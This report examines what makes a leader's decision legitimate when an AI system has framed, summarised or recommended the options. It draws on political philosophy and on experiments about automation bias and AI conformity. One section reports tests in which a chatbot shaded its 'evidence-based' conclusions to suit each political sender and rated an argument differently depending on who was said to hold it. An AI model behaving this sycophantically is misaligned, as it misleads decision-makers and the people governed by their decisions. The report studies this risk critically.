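# When AI proposals inform leaders' decisions: what makes the decision legitimate

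## What legitimacy means and which decisions are at issue

Legitimacy is the rightful standing of a decision and of whoever makes it. A legitimate decision gives people a reason to accept it even when they think it is mistaken. Political philosophers have mostly studied the legitimacy of states, which tax and imprison people who never individually agreed to their rule. The question now also comes up when leaders consult AI systems before they act. A minister, a hospital manager or a company director can ask a language model, a program that answers questions in ordinary prose, to set out a problem, list the options and recommend one, and a person then makes the decision and signs it.

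Suppose a city council has to save money on its buses. An official describes the problem to an AI system, which returns a ranked list of four ways to cut the service. The councillors debate the options, vote for the top one and announce it as their own decision, which it legally is. Residents who lose their route may still ask why the list included only cuts and not a rise in parking charges, and who decided that. The councillors may not know. The list is an AI proposal, meaning an option, ranking, summary or recommendation that an AI system produces for a person who will decide. The council is the decision-maker, the body with the formal authority to decide and the duty to answer for the decision.

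### Standing, and belief in standing

Adams and Greene's *Legitimacy* (2023), in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, describes political legitimacy as a ruling organisation's standing to exercise its authority and power. Empirical researchers measure how far people believe that a government has that standing, while normative theorists ask whether it does. The empirical tradition goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who called a regime legitimate when its participants held certain beliefs about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). In this report, "perceived legitimacy" means such beliefs, and "legitimacy" alone means the standing itself.

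Decisions, like institutions, can be legitimate or illegitimate, so a council entitled to run the buses may still make a particular decision illegitimately. Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, and a resident can think the bus cut unjust while accepting that the council was entitled to make it. Philip Pettit separates the two further, holding that a state that imposes a just order in an improper way is illegitimate.

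Five other ideas are easy to confuse with legitimacy, and an example is enough to separate each.

- **Legality.** Apartheid South Africa passed statutes and its courts enforced them, but the regime had no rightful claim on the majority it shut out of the vote.
- **Fairness.** A girl who chooses the family dinner on her birthday may ignore her brother's wishes, in an example from Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. The choice is hers all the same.
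- **Accuracy.** A spectator who sees the winning move in a chess game may not reach over and play it.
- **Trust.** Average trust in the European Union fell from 57 to 33 per cent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, according to *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap*. Nobody would infer that the Union had lost two fifths of its right to act. Whether it lost any depends on what its institutions did in those years, and a poll cannot settle that.
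- **Public acceptance.** Volkswagen and Enron both passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came out.

### Stone and Mittelstadt's charge

The last of these examples also comes from Stone and Mittelstadt, who think that people writing about automated decisions share these confusions. They discuss any system that fully or partly automates decisions about people, such as university admissions, job screening and bail. They make two complaints.

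Some critics object that scholars of technology treat legitimacy as a matter of public belief. They cite danah boyd, who wrote in 2020 that the legitimacy of data comes from a shared belief that the data are sound. They argue that someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice, and would not withdraw it on learning that most people approve. Public opinion is also a poor guide to the legitimacy of automated systems, because people stop questioning institutions that have become part of daily life, calculation looks objective, and owners often keep secret how the systems work.

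The other complaint is that good performance gets mistaken for legitimacy. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt separate three questions about power: who holds it, how they exercise it, and to what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness bear on how power is exercised, and expertise bears on both how and to what ends. Legitimacy, they argue, is about who holds it. If you invest brilliantly and your friend squanders money, you would run your friend's finances better than your friend does, but you have no right to run them. Yet Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, for instance, attributed the legitimacy crisis of automated government to the agencies' loss of expertise and efficiency, which suggests that an agency with expert staff and an accurate system would have no legitimacy problem. Stone and Mittelstadt fear that arguments of this kind would justify giving power to anyone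 whose software works.

Stone and Mittelstadt look instead for conditions under which one person may hold power over another although both are free and equal. They first consider consent, which fails where the stakes are high because people cannot agree to a system they do not know about, and a defendant whose court uses a risk score cannot take the case elsewhere. Rawls's public reason, justification in terms that no reasonable person would reject, suits constitutional fundamentals but does not settle detailed questions such as how many wrongful detentions to risk for public safety. They place most hope in democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who receives power and within what limits. Citizens need not vote on technical matters. A parliament, for example, can license insurers and forbid them to discriminate, but let them set the premiums. Where citizens are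 unequal in money and education, authorisation confers only a degree of legitimacy, which Stone and Mittelstadt think is still worth having. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) starts from early modern Reformed political thought and arrives at much the same question of who authorises algorithmic power, through what institutions and on what terms.

The complaint about public belief mostly holds up, though more as a criticism of a habit in the field than of particular authors. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that they often cannot tell whether a writer has confused belief with standing or has simply chosen to study belief, which is a respectable subject. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) still shows the habit. It openly adopts the sociological sense of legitimacy, then uses the word to cover two questions that can have different answers: by what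 right someone sets a system's objectives, and whether the people living under the system accept that authority as justified.

David Beetham took a position in between, which Stone and Mittelstadt do not discuss. He held that power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. On that view, the council has to argue from what the bus passengers already think about need, cost and desert, and their approval of the council is not by itself proof of legitimacy.

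The complaint about performance is shakier because it takes a side in an open dispute. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. On this view, legitimacy depends largely on competence, so a writer who ties it to expertise is not necessarily confused. Stone and Mittelstadt know this view and reject it, but the example of the friend's finances gives them little support, because the friend is entitled to waste their own money. No one owns a bus network in that way, and someone has to make decisions about it for everyone, so it is less obvious what is wrong with preferring the person who knows about buses.

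The better argument on their side comes from Rawls and Jeremy Waldron, who object that a justification by total benefit will persuade only those who come out ahead. It has nothing to offer the passenger who loses her route, and she is the person to whom the decision most needs justifying. (Whether an AI system's superior accuracy could change this is a matter for the discussion of expertise.)

Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Wang and colleagues, whom they criticise, called accuracy, efficiency and fairness necessary for legitimacy but never claimed they were enough. They also allow that when the law grants a power on condition that its holder use it fairly, using it unfairly is illegitimate because it falls outside the grant. So their criticism holds only in a narrower form. Good performance alone does not give anyone the standing to decide, though a decision-maker can lose that standing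 by performing badly.

### Who had a say, how it went, how it turned out

Political scientists have terms for the possible sources of a decision's legitimacy. These terms come largely from debates about the European Union, whose institutions govern at some distance from voters. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) starts from the requirement that a legitimating argument must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* (Scharpf, 2004) similarly holds that rule needs legitimation when it goes against people's preferences or harms their interests.

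Scharpf draws two kinds of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Under input legitimacy, or government by the people, decisions bind because they originate in the preferences of those they bind. Under output legitimacy, or government for the people, they bind because they solve common problems that individuals and markets cannot. Seeking input legitimacy through consensus may block every effective solution. Under majority rule, the minority has a reason to go along only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, which requires a sense of shared fate. Output legitimacy needs courts, rights and elections to stop officials from mistaking their own interest for the common one.

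In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt (2010) added throughput, the quality of the work inside the "black box" where demands become decisions, and associated it with governing *with* the people through consultation. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to organised interests.

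She also claims that good results may make up for low participation, and wide participation for poor results, but that even the best procedure, or throughput, makes up for neither, and a corrupt or biased one discredits both. For example, the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal obscured its achievements, including its work on enlarging the Union.

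Stone and Mittelstadt's first complaint applies to part of this. Schmidt describes the trade-offs largely in terms of what citizens will see as making up for what, so her evidence concerns perceived legitimacy, and the claim about standing needs a separate defence. The bus case readily provides one. The council could log every prompt, publish the system's answers and have an auditor check the arithmetic, all of which is throughput. But if no passenger had any influence on which options were considered, and the new timetable strands the hospital's night shift, the records would show clearly how the council went wrong without correcting the mistake.

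### Five roles of an AI system

Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers already conferred by law need no new legitimation. A lender who may lawfully set the terms of a loan, for example, may often use software to set them. They think new legitimation is needed when a relation of power is new, either because someone new has acquired influence or because the old power has changed. Their example is COMPAS, a score meant to inform decisions about holding defendants before trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and gave judges an opaque new basis for their rulings. Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that AI creates no such requirement when it enters a system that was already coercive. The dispute is hard to settle in general because so much depends on what the AI does. It could play any of five roles in the council's decision.

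| Role | What the system does for the council | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Counts Sunday passengers on each route | Everything that turns on the figures |
| Summarising | Reduces 3,000 consultation replies to a page | Weighing the points that reached the page |
| Framing | Presents the problem as one of operating cost, with certain causes, interests and options | Choosing within that picture, or rejecting it |
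| Recommending | Ranks the options and advises one | Accepting or refusing the advice |
| Deciding | Changes the timetable without anyone's approval | Setting it up, and perhaps undoing what it did |

Summarising, framing and recommending are the difficult roles for legitimacy. If a count of passengers is wrong, someone can count again, though choosing what to count already involves a little framing. Deciding most directly raises the question of who holds power. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that authorisation is a relation between humans, so a chain of authority that ends in an algorithm leads back to no one. When a system summarises, frames or recommends, the chain does end in a person, but it is unclear how much that person decided. An experiment on EU policy-making, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), distinguished decisions by politicians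 alone and by systems alone from a hybrid in which politicians choose among decisions that a system suggests. The council's situation is nearly the same as the hybrid.

An algorithm's recommendation can become the decision in practice, even when a person is formally responsible for deciding. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare, advises designers to make algorithmic measures suggestions, never mandated outcomes, and to supply several measures instead of a single score so that staff have something to interpret. That advice is sensible, but labelling an output a suggestion does not ensure that it remains one. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, whatever the system understands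 of its role. For example, an office gives a ranking considerable authority if it makes staff explain in writing every departure from the ranking but never asks why they followed it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* describes human oversight in bail, immigration, welfare and child protection as increasingly nominal. Where that is so, the system's recommendation is in effect the decision, even if it is officially recorded as a recommendation.

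### Whom the decision-maker answers to

A public authority answers to everyone it governs, including those who voted against it. It can compel them, and they can remove its leaders at elections and challenge its acts in court. A company board answers first to shareholders, within legal limits. Stone and Mittelstadt note that its power to hire, dismiss and set prices comes from laws that a state has already legitimated. When a board closes a warehouse on an AI system's advice, the workers usually have no vote. Some countries, including Germany, give employees seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras have argued for workplace democracy more generally.

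The standard defence of that pattern is that workers and customers can leave, which is a good defence when they have somewhere to go. If every bank uses similar software, or the only school without algorithmic admissions is two hours away, leaving is not a real alternative, and Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives. Social media companies faced a version of this problem when, according to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the public began to ask why a handful of firms should set the terms of online speech. A board therefore owes outsiders more the harder its decisions are to avoid, and a company that people cannot avoid has much the same relation to them as a public authority. How much more it owes is hard to say in general, but Scharpf, in a later chapter, treats legitimacy as a relation rather than a constant property of policies or political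 systems, which is at least a reason not to hold city councils and boardrooms to a single standard.

### Four conditions to test

The council in the example had authority before it consulted any system. It is debatable what else its decision needs once an AI system has supplied the options, and there are four serious proposals. The first is that the council must be able to give dissenters, the people subject to the decision who argued or would have argued against it, reasons addressed to them. It is unclear whether reasons composed by a machine would meet this condition. The second is that those affected must take part, perhaps before anyone has fixed the options. The third requires demonstrated expertise, meaning competence at the kind of judgement in question, shown by a record that others can check. Stone and Mittelstadt's argument suggests that expertise cannot confer authority, but leaves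 room for the claim that a decision made without it loses some. The fourth requires scrutiny of who benefits and who is harmed, including the company that built the system. Each of the four may be necessary, merely helpful, or a substitute for something the decision-maker would rather not provide.

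## How an AI system shapes a choice before anyone decides

Councillors who cut a bus route on an AI system's advice have a ready defence, which is that a human decided. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The council has the authority to decide about the buses.
2. The council was free to reject the system's proposal.
3. So the decision is as legitimate as it would have been without AI.

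The conclusion makes a comparison, so it matters what would have happened without AI. A transport officer would most likely have drawn up the options. Councillors could have asked her why the list had no rise in parking charges, and her employer could have disciplined her for leaving out something important. Now suppose the four options had arrived in an anonymous letter, and the council had debated them and picked one. The council would have had the same authority and the same freedom to refuse, but residents could fairly complain that nobody could tell them where the options came from. Both premises are true of the anonymous letter, yet the conclusion is doubtful. The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise, that someone answers for the process that set the options.

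A council that answers for a set of options must be able to explain why it contained these and no others. By adopting the options, the council can accept responsibility for them, as ministers do for papers they did not write, and voters can punish councillors for a bad timetable whoever drafted it. But if the council's only explanation is that the system produced these options, it has accepted the blame without answering for them. The Swiss government's competence network for AI sets a similar standard. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026), a study by AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation in Germany and Switzerland, reports that the network requires officials to be able to justify at any time a decision based on the results of generative AI.

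The premise about authority is usually true, though it can be hard to say when an official was exercising that authority. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. He asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks, and asks again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements may be sincere, but the ministry has no official record of chatbot use that helps form the minister's thinking, and nobody there answers for it.

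The other two premises need more testing, because an AI system can affect the options and also the person who chooses among them.

### Framing

Framing a problem means choosing the goal, causes, interests and options used to present it. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's guidelines for AlgorithmWatch, gives an invented example in which an official asks a chatbot for the best approach to reducing urban traffic congestion. One answer recommends congestion pricing, a charge for driving at busy times, as the most efficient solution because it cuts peak traffic by 15 to 25 per cent, raises money for public transport and has the support of economists. Another recommends more public transport because it addresses the root cause, serves all income levels equally and reduces emissions. Helming and Marsh consider both answers factually defensible.

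The official asked for the "best" approach without saying what it should be best at, so each answer has to supply a standard, efficiency in one and equity in the other. That standard determines which facts are relevant, a percentage cut in traffic or the effect on people with different incomes, and which people the answer mentions. The case for pricing does not mention low-income commuters. The recommendation has already settled the most political part of the question, how to weigh efficiency against equity, by the time the official reads it, and does not state this as a separate claim that anyone could dispute. She could check the figure of 15 to 25 per cent and find it correct without noticing that this choice had been made.

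AlgorithmWatch criticizes official guidance for assuming that reviewers can tell what the AI contributed. The British government's AI Playbook, for example, tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs".

The official also influences the framing. In a scene Helming and Marsh wrote to illustrate their guidelines, the chatbot answers the plain question with congestion pricing, and recommends public transport only after an official asks how to limit costs for low-income commuters. So the answer takes those commuters into account only if the official thinks to mention them. The same may have happened with the buses. If the council's official asked how to cut the cost of the service, her wording is part of the reason the list left out parking charges. It may be impossible to tell afterwards how much was due to her wording and how much to the system, which is one reason nobody ends up answering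 for the omission.

### Agreement with the user's view

In AI, sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answer to what the user seems to want to hear. Official guidance can accidentally encourage it. Some guides advise officials to give a chatbot context, such as which minister a briefing is for. The prompt then contains a clue about which conclusion would be welcome, and the answer leans that way while still reading as a neutral assessment. To the minister, it looks as if an independent source agrees with her.

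AlgorithmWatch tested this with an invented parliamentary hearing on the regulation of AI. The prompt asked a model to answer two emails. One, from the office of the German Social Democrat Saskia Esken, supported strong regulation and raised concerns about dominant firms. The other, from the office of the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, raised concerns that sweeping rules would burden companies. Both offices asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties. According to the reply to Esken's office, the evidence favoured strong regulation, while according to the reply to Merz's, it favoured caution. Both replies gave their confidence as "medium".

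These tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch reports that other similar changes had no such effect and that the chatbot sometimes pointed out that the prompt was steering it. The two emails had different senders but also expressed different worries, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so we can't attribute the result to the politician's name alone. This matters less than it would in a laboratory, because real requests from political offices usually include a name, a party and a worry. The result shows that asking for both the evidence and the uncertainties is not a reliable safeguard.

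Another of AlgorithmWatch's tests changed only the source of an argument in favour of nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. The rating fell to 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, with the explanation that an opponent of nuclear power was unlikely to hold such a view. Many people would instead give extra weight to an argument that had convinced an opponent. If a system with this tendency summarised the replies to a bus consultation, it might play down one from a drivers' association that wanted to keep the buses, even though that is perhaps the reply councillors would most like to know about.

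### Many users, one answer

Helming and Marsh call it convergence when many users receive similar framings and recommendations because a model falls back on a few standard answers. Suppose three departments consult a chatbot about the same problem. Their officials have read the same guidance and word the question in much the same way, so the answers have the same headings, trade-offs and obvious recommendation. The minister then receives three papers that look like independent judgements, and she reasonably gives their agreement more weight than any one paper. Helming and Marsh advise teams to treat such similarity as shared influence. They do not measure how often convergence occurs, so for now it is only a plausible risk.

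AlgorithmWatch gives an example that it admits cannot be proven. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that included high rates for some extremely poor countries that rarely buy American goods. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the numbers, and several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits, though they warned that it was extremely simplistic. Even if no official consulted a chatbot, the episode suggests that asking a second chatbot can be a poor check on the first.

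Agreement among AI systems also measurably affects the people who see it. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform and gave each 50 cases to judge. Depending on the task, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. Every system was right in exactly 70 per cent of cases.

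Three advisers were better than one in two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent in the income task, and the median rose from about 64 to 68 per cent in the dating task. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one. The results for panels of three show that agreement among the advisers affected behaviour much more than their number did.

| Task | Switched to the majority's answer when all three systems agreed | Switched when one system dissented |
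|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% |

Unanimity did the most harm to people whose first answer was correct. In the income task, they kept that answer 21 per cent of the time when all three systems were wrong, and 60 per cent of the time when only two were. In the reoffending task, with panels of five systems, people switched their answer 67 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38 per cent of the time when one system dissented. Giving the systems faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on how far people followed them.

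Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, since the systems were more accurate when they agreed. A minister's position differs from the participants' in two ways. The advisers in the experiment were decision trees, simple statistical models that sort cases by a series of tests, and GPT-4o only wrote up their reasons. More importantly, every case had a correct answer, unlike the choice between charging drivers and building tram lines. Tsuchiya and Baba mention earlier research in which people discussing social issues did not take agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability. The danger is therefore probably greatest in the parts of a briefing that look factual, such as forecasts of traffic or cost.

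### The fluent first draft

Before a group can discuss a problem, somebody has to turn scattered notes into an organised account of it. Learning for Sustainability's *AI and the authority of the first synthesis*, an essay by a practitioner who helps teams with strategy and evaluation, describes how a chatbot's draft tends to set the categories for the discussion that follows. People respond to the draft they are given, so they correct its wording and add details under its headings. If the draft smoothed over a disagreement, there is no heading for it, and it may not come up again. Human drafts have the same effect, but a chatbot produces one much faster and in finished-sounding prose, so people are more inclined to improve it than to ask whether it describes the right problem.

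AlgorithmWatch warns that as chatbot answers pass from officials to senior officials to ministers, nobody may ask why some principles came ahead of others. Each reader may assume that someone lower down has already asked.

The essay rests on its author's experience, and the one case it describes in detail went well. A small team writing a strategy could not think beyond the way its work was already organised. The author asked an AI tool for a draft and told the team it was AI-generated. The draft covered functions and dependencies that nobody had mentioned, and the team then rewrote most of it. Learning for Sustainability gives much of the credit to the disclosure, which made people more willing to test the draft, and warns that a group with less time might simply have accepted it. A council that could think of nothing but cuts might have benefited from such a draft. Whether a first draft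 narrows or widens a discussion depends a good deal on how people receive it.

### How free people are to refuse

The council was free to reject the proposal in the sense that no rule or superior obliged it to accept. Almost every minister and board has that freedom, so it proves little. The defence holds only if councillors can recognise a bad proposal and act on that judgment. Recent experiments suggest that people often can when they have some way to check.

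*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

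In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI.

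They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. It is based on almost as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already agreed with the system and had no reason to change their answer.

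The result for the cadets is encouraging, but it is hard to apply to leaders, partly because cadets are not commanders. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew more about AI, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training made the difference. The task matters even more, because the cadets could look at the aircraft, whereas councillors cannot look at an option that never reached their list. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design captured only mistakes of acting on bad advice, not mistakes of failing to act because the system raised no alert. Overlooking a missing option is a mistake of the second kind.

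Moral questions give people less to check an answer against. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group answered on a video call with six people who were secretly following a script. The rest heard answers from a supposed AI, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against generally accepted moral norms.

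Participants conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the AI that gave none (Cohen's d = 0.80, meaning the averages were 0.8 standard deviations apart, conventionally a large effect). Conformity to the AI that gave reasons did not differ significantly from conformity to the human majority (d = 0.22), but with about 40 people in each group, the study was too small to show that the two had equal influence.

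Participants' public and private answers may be more revealing. They gave each answer aloud and also wrote it on a form. On the call with other people, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many participants were only going along with the group. With the reasoning AI, 2.6 per cent differed. One participant called the AI's contribution "something of a hint" and still felt the decision was entirely their own. If that reaction is common, a minister's honest statement that she made up her own mind is weak evidence that the proposal did not influence her.

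The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on its finding. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, and the dilemmas were far from ordinary policy. Venerina and colleagues also count closeness to the control group's answers as conformity, although they wrote the advice to oppose those answers, so their description of the measure cannot be quite right.

Survey evidence on leaders already in office comes from British business. Confluent, which sells data-streaming technology, commissioned a poll of 200 owners, chief executives and other senior executives. The market research agency 3Gem conducted it in the second half of 2025 (Salivio, 2026, *UK leaders back data streaming engineers for faster AI*). ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62 per cent said they used AI to make most of their decisions, 46 per cent relied on it more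 than on their colleagues' advice, and 70 per cent second-guessed their own judgement when AI contradicted it. Some 27 per cent used it for hiring and firing. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* adds that 65 per cent found decision-making less collaborative since they adopted AI.

Confluent stands to gain from these answers, because it recommends better real-time data, which is its business, as the remedy for blind trust in AI. The same poll found that 85 per cent of leaders wanted to hire a data streaming engineer. The headline figure is also uncertain, because *Quick Thinking 2.0* says only that 62 per cent "use AI to make their decisions", without saying that this means most decisions, and reports that 59 per cent still frequently rely on gut instinct. All these findings rely on executives' accounts of their own behaviour.

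Reconsidering is a normal response to contrary advice, so the 70 per cent figure for second-guessing, taken at face value, is not necessarily a bad sign. The drop in collaboration is more troubling, because it is often a colleague who notices a missing option, and 62 per cent of the executives told Confluent that they lacked the time to analyse data before a decision was due.

### Human advisers frame choices too

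A civil servant who presents three options, two of them plainly unacceptable, frames the choice as firmly as any chatbot could. AlgorithmWatch concedes that bias and unclear influence have always been risks in government. Advice from an AI is also not necessarily more influential than advice from a person. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials after advice from an AI and in 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant. If framing by someone else made a decision illegitimate, hardly any decision of a modern government would be legitimate, so critics of AI proposals have to show that AI has changed something else.

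One change is that a single bias can affect many more papers. A transport officer who is biased against parking charges affects only the papers she writes, while a widely used chatbot with the same bias affects papers in every office that asks it about transport. In the summer of 2025, Redbox, the British government's own chatbot, had more than 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because departments could now get Microsoft's Copilot free of charge.

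Shared defaults make this worse. A minister who suspects an adviser of bias can ask another with different training or politics. If chatbots tend to give the same standard answers, a second one offers less of a correction. The opposition party and the residents' association may also have consulted chatbots, in which case even their objections to a plan could start from the plan's framing. This part of the argument depends on chatbots converging on the same answers, and the evidence for that is thin.

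An AI system also lacks the accountability of a human adviser, whatever that evidence shows. A council committee can summon the transport officer, ask what she left out, and compare her advice with what she said last year. She has a reputation and a job to lose. A chatbot can answer if asked why it omitted parking charges, but it loses nothing if the answer is poor. The company that built it probably doesn't know about the bus route. Learning for Sustainability makes the related point that groups cannot see whose perspective an AI draft carries, because the draft has no visible author.

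Accountability for human advice is often patchy too. A lobbyist's paragraph can end up in a briefing without anyone knowing who wrote it, and a decision based on it has the same defect as one based on the anonymous letter. Chatbots even have an advantage, because an official can repeat a question with a different goal or reader and compare the answers, which is awkward with a colleague who remembers the first time. Helming and Marsh base their checking procedure partly on such comparisons, and they want one named person to answer for whatever a team accepts from a chatbot. That person can supply the premise missing from the council's defence if she can tell residents why parking charges were never on the list.

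## The reasons owed to people who disagree

Suppose the official who consulted the chatbot can tell residents why parking charges were never on the list. She might say that nobody thought of them, that councillors were afraid of motorists, or that the county controls parking charges and would take two years to change them. Any of these could be true, but only the last gives the woman who lost her bus route a reason to put up with the result.

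The passenger's neighbour drives to work and wanted the council to spend less. He would have accepted the cut for a bad reason or for none, so his acceptance is no evidence that the reason was good. The passenger is worse off because of the cut and has every motive to look for a flaw in the decision. She is also the only one of the two being asked to accept a result she dislikes as legitimate. An explanation should therefore be judged by whether it gives people who disagree something they can weigh, dispute and, if it is false, refute. That is a more sensible test than whether they are persuaded, which would give the most stubborn a veto.

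### Explanation, justification and transparency

An explanation is an account of how a decision came about. A justification is a set of reasons offered to show that the decision is right or permissible. Transparency means making the records or workings behind a decision available to others. People often ask for one of these when they need another.

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, recall a sketch from the British television comedy *Little Britain* in which an official types a claimant's details into her computer and announces, "Computer says no." They imagine her turning the screen round to show the claimant the entire algorithm. The claimant would understand the decision no better, even though she had hidden nothing.

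An explanation that everyone understands can still fail to justify a decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. A seasonal worker might earn 26,000 Australian dollars from January to June and nothing from July to December, when she claims benefits. The scheme would spread her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, record 1,000 dollars for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and bill her for the supposed overpayment. This explanation is easy to understand and fully accounts for her notice, but it also shows that the notice was wrong.

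Leaders can also justify a decision without explaining it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) calls an account a "mere justification" if it shows that an act is permissible but not how it came about. A "justifying explanation" shows both. The council might have sound transport reasons for cutting the route, even though councillors chose it because it was at the top of the list. If they publish only the transport reasons, the passenger has a justification but no explanation. Whether she is entitled to both depends on why anyone owes her reasons.

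### Public reason

Rawls began with the fact that free people who reason in good faith still disagree about religion, morality and how to live. Yet they live under the same laws, which the state enforces with power that belongs to all of them equally. He concluded that free and equal citizens should justify their use of that power with reasons they can reasonably expect others to accept, at least where the constitution and basic justice are at stake. For example, a minister who closes shops on Sundays because God commanded a day of rest gives a reason that only believers can accept. If she argues instead that shop workers need the same day off as their families, an atheist can weigh the argument as well as anyone.

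*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) applies this idea to algorithms. Asking a bank to justify its lending software may settle little, because the bank and the applicant can disagree about what counts as a good justification. Binns holds that reasonable people will always differ over whether to believe a system's outputs and whether it is right to act on them. For example, an applicant may think that her browsing habits are no reason to refuse her a loan, even if such habits predict default well. Public reason would supply a common standard, because the bank would have to defend its system using principles that she could share.

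On this view, if a chatbot ranked the bus cut first, the council has to give the passenger the reasons behind the ranking, such as the cost per passenger or the existence of another route. Those reasons carry the same weight whoever put them together. The ranking alone doesn't give her a reason to accept the cut, because she can reasonably decline to rely on a chatbot's judgment about what her town owes her.

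Somebody has to decide which dissenters count as "reasonable", so a theory meant to protect dissenters can exclude inconvenient ones by defining them as unreasonable. Defenders can answer that reasonableness requires only a willingness to offer and accept fair terms, which most bus passengers have. That answer is more convincing for disputes about buses than for disputes about abortion. Even among reasonable people, public reason rarely settles detailed questions, as Stone and Mittelstadt objected. Efficiency and equity are both public reasons, so the chatbot's case for congestion pricing and its case for public transport would both pass. Public reason rules out some justifications and leaves the choice among the rest to politics.

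As Lazar points out, Rawls also required only that the state's coercive acts be justifiable, which they can be whatever led to them. Councillors who picked the top item on a list without thinking could meet this requirement if someone later found good reasons for their choice.

### A duty to the whole community

Lazar wants more than that. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Power over others threatens individual freedom, equality between people and a community's control of its own affairs.
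2. To remove the threat, those who govern must follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation. Good results are not enough.
3. Members of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern them meet these standards.
4. They can find out only if those who govern can explain how they reached their decisions and who made them.
5. So those who govern owe the community explanations.

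Lazar calls the third step the publicity requirement and defends it with an example. A town uses a computer to pick 100 special constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. He may be one of the hundred, but neither you nor any bystander can confirm it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the stranger authority and failed.

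Those who govern must be able to explain their decisions when asked, but they don't have to explain every decision unprompted. They must satisfy a reasonably competent citizen, which doesn't require describing how a neural network works internally. Lazar wants them to explain which rules they applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike, and who had authority at each step. Where secrecy is necessary, as in military operations, they can explain the decision to elected representatives in private.

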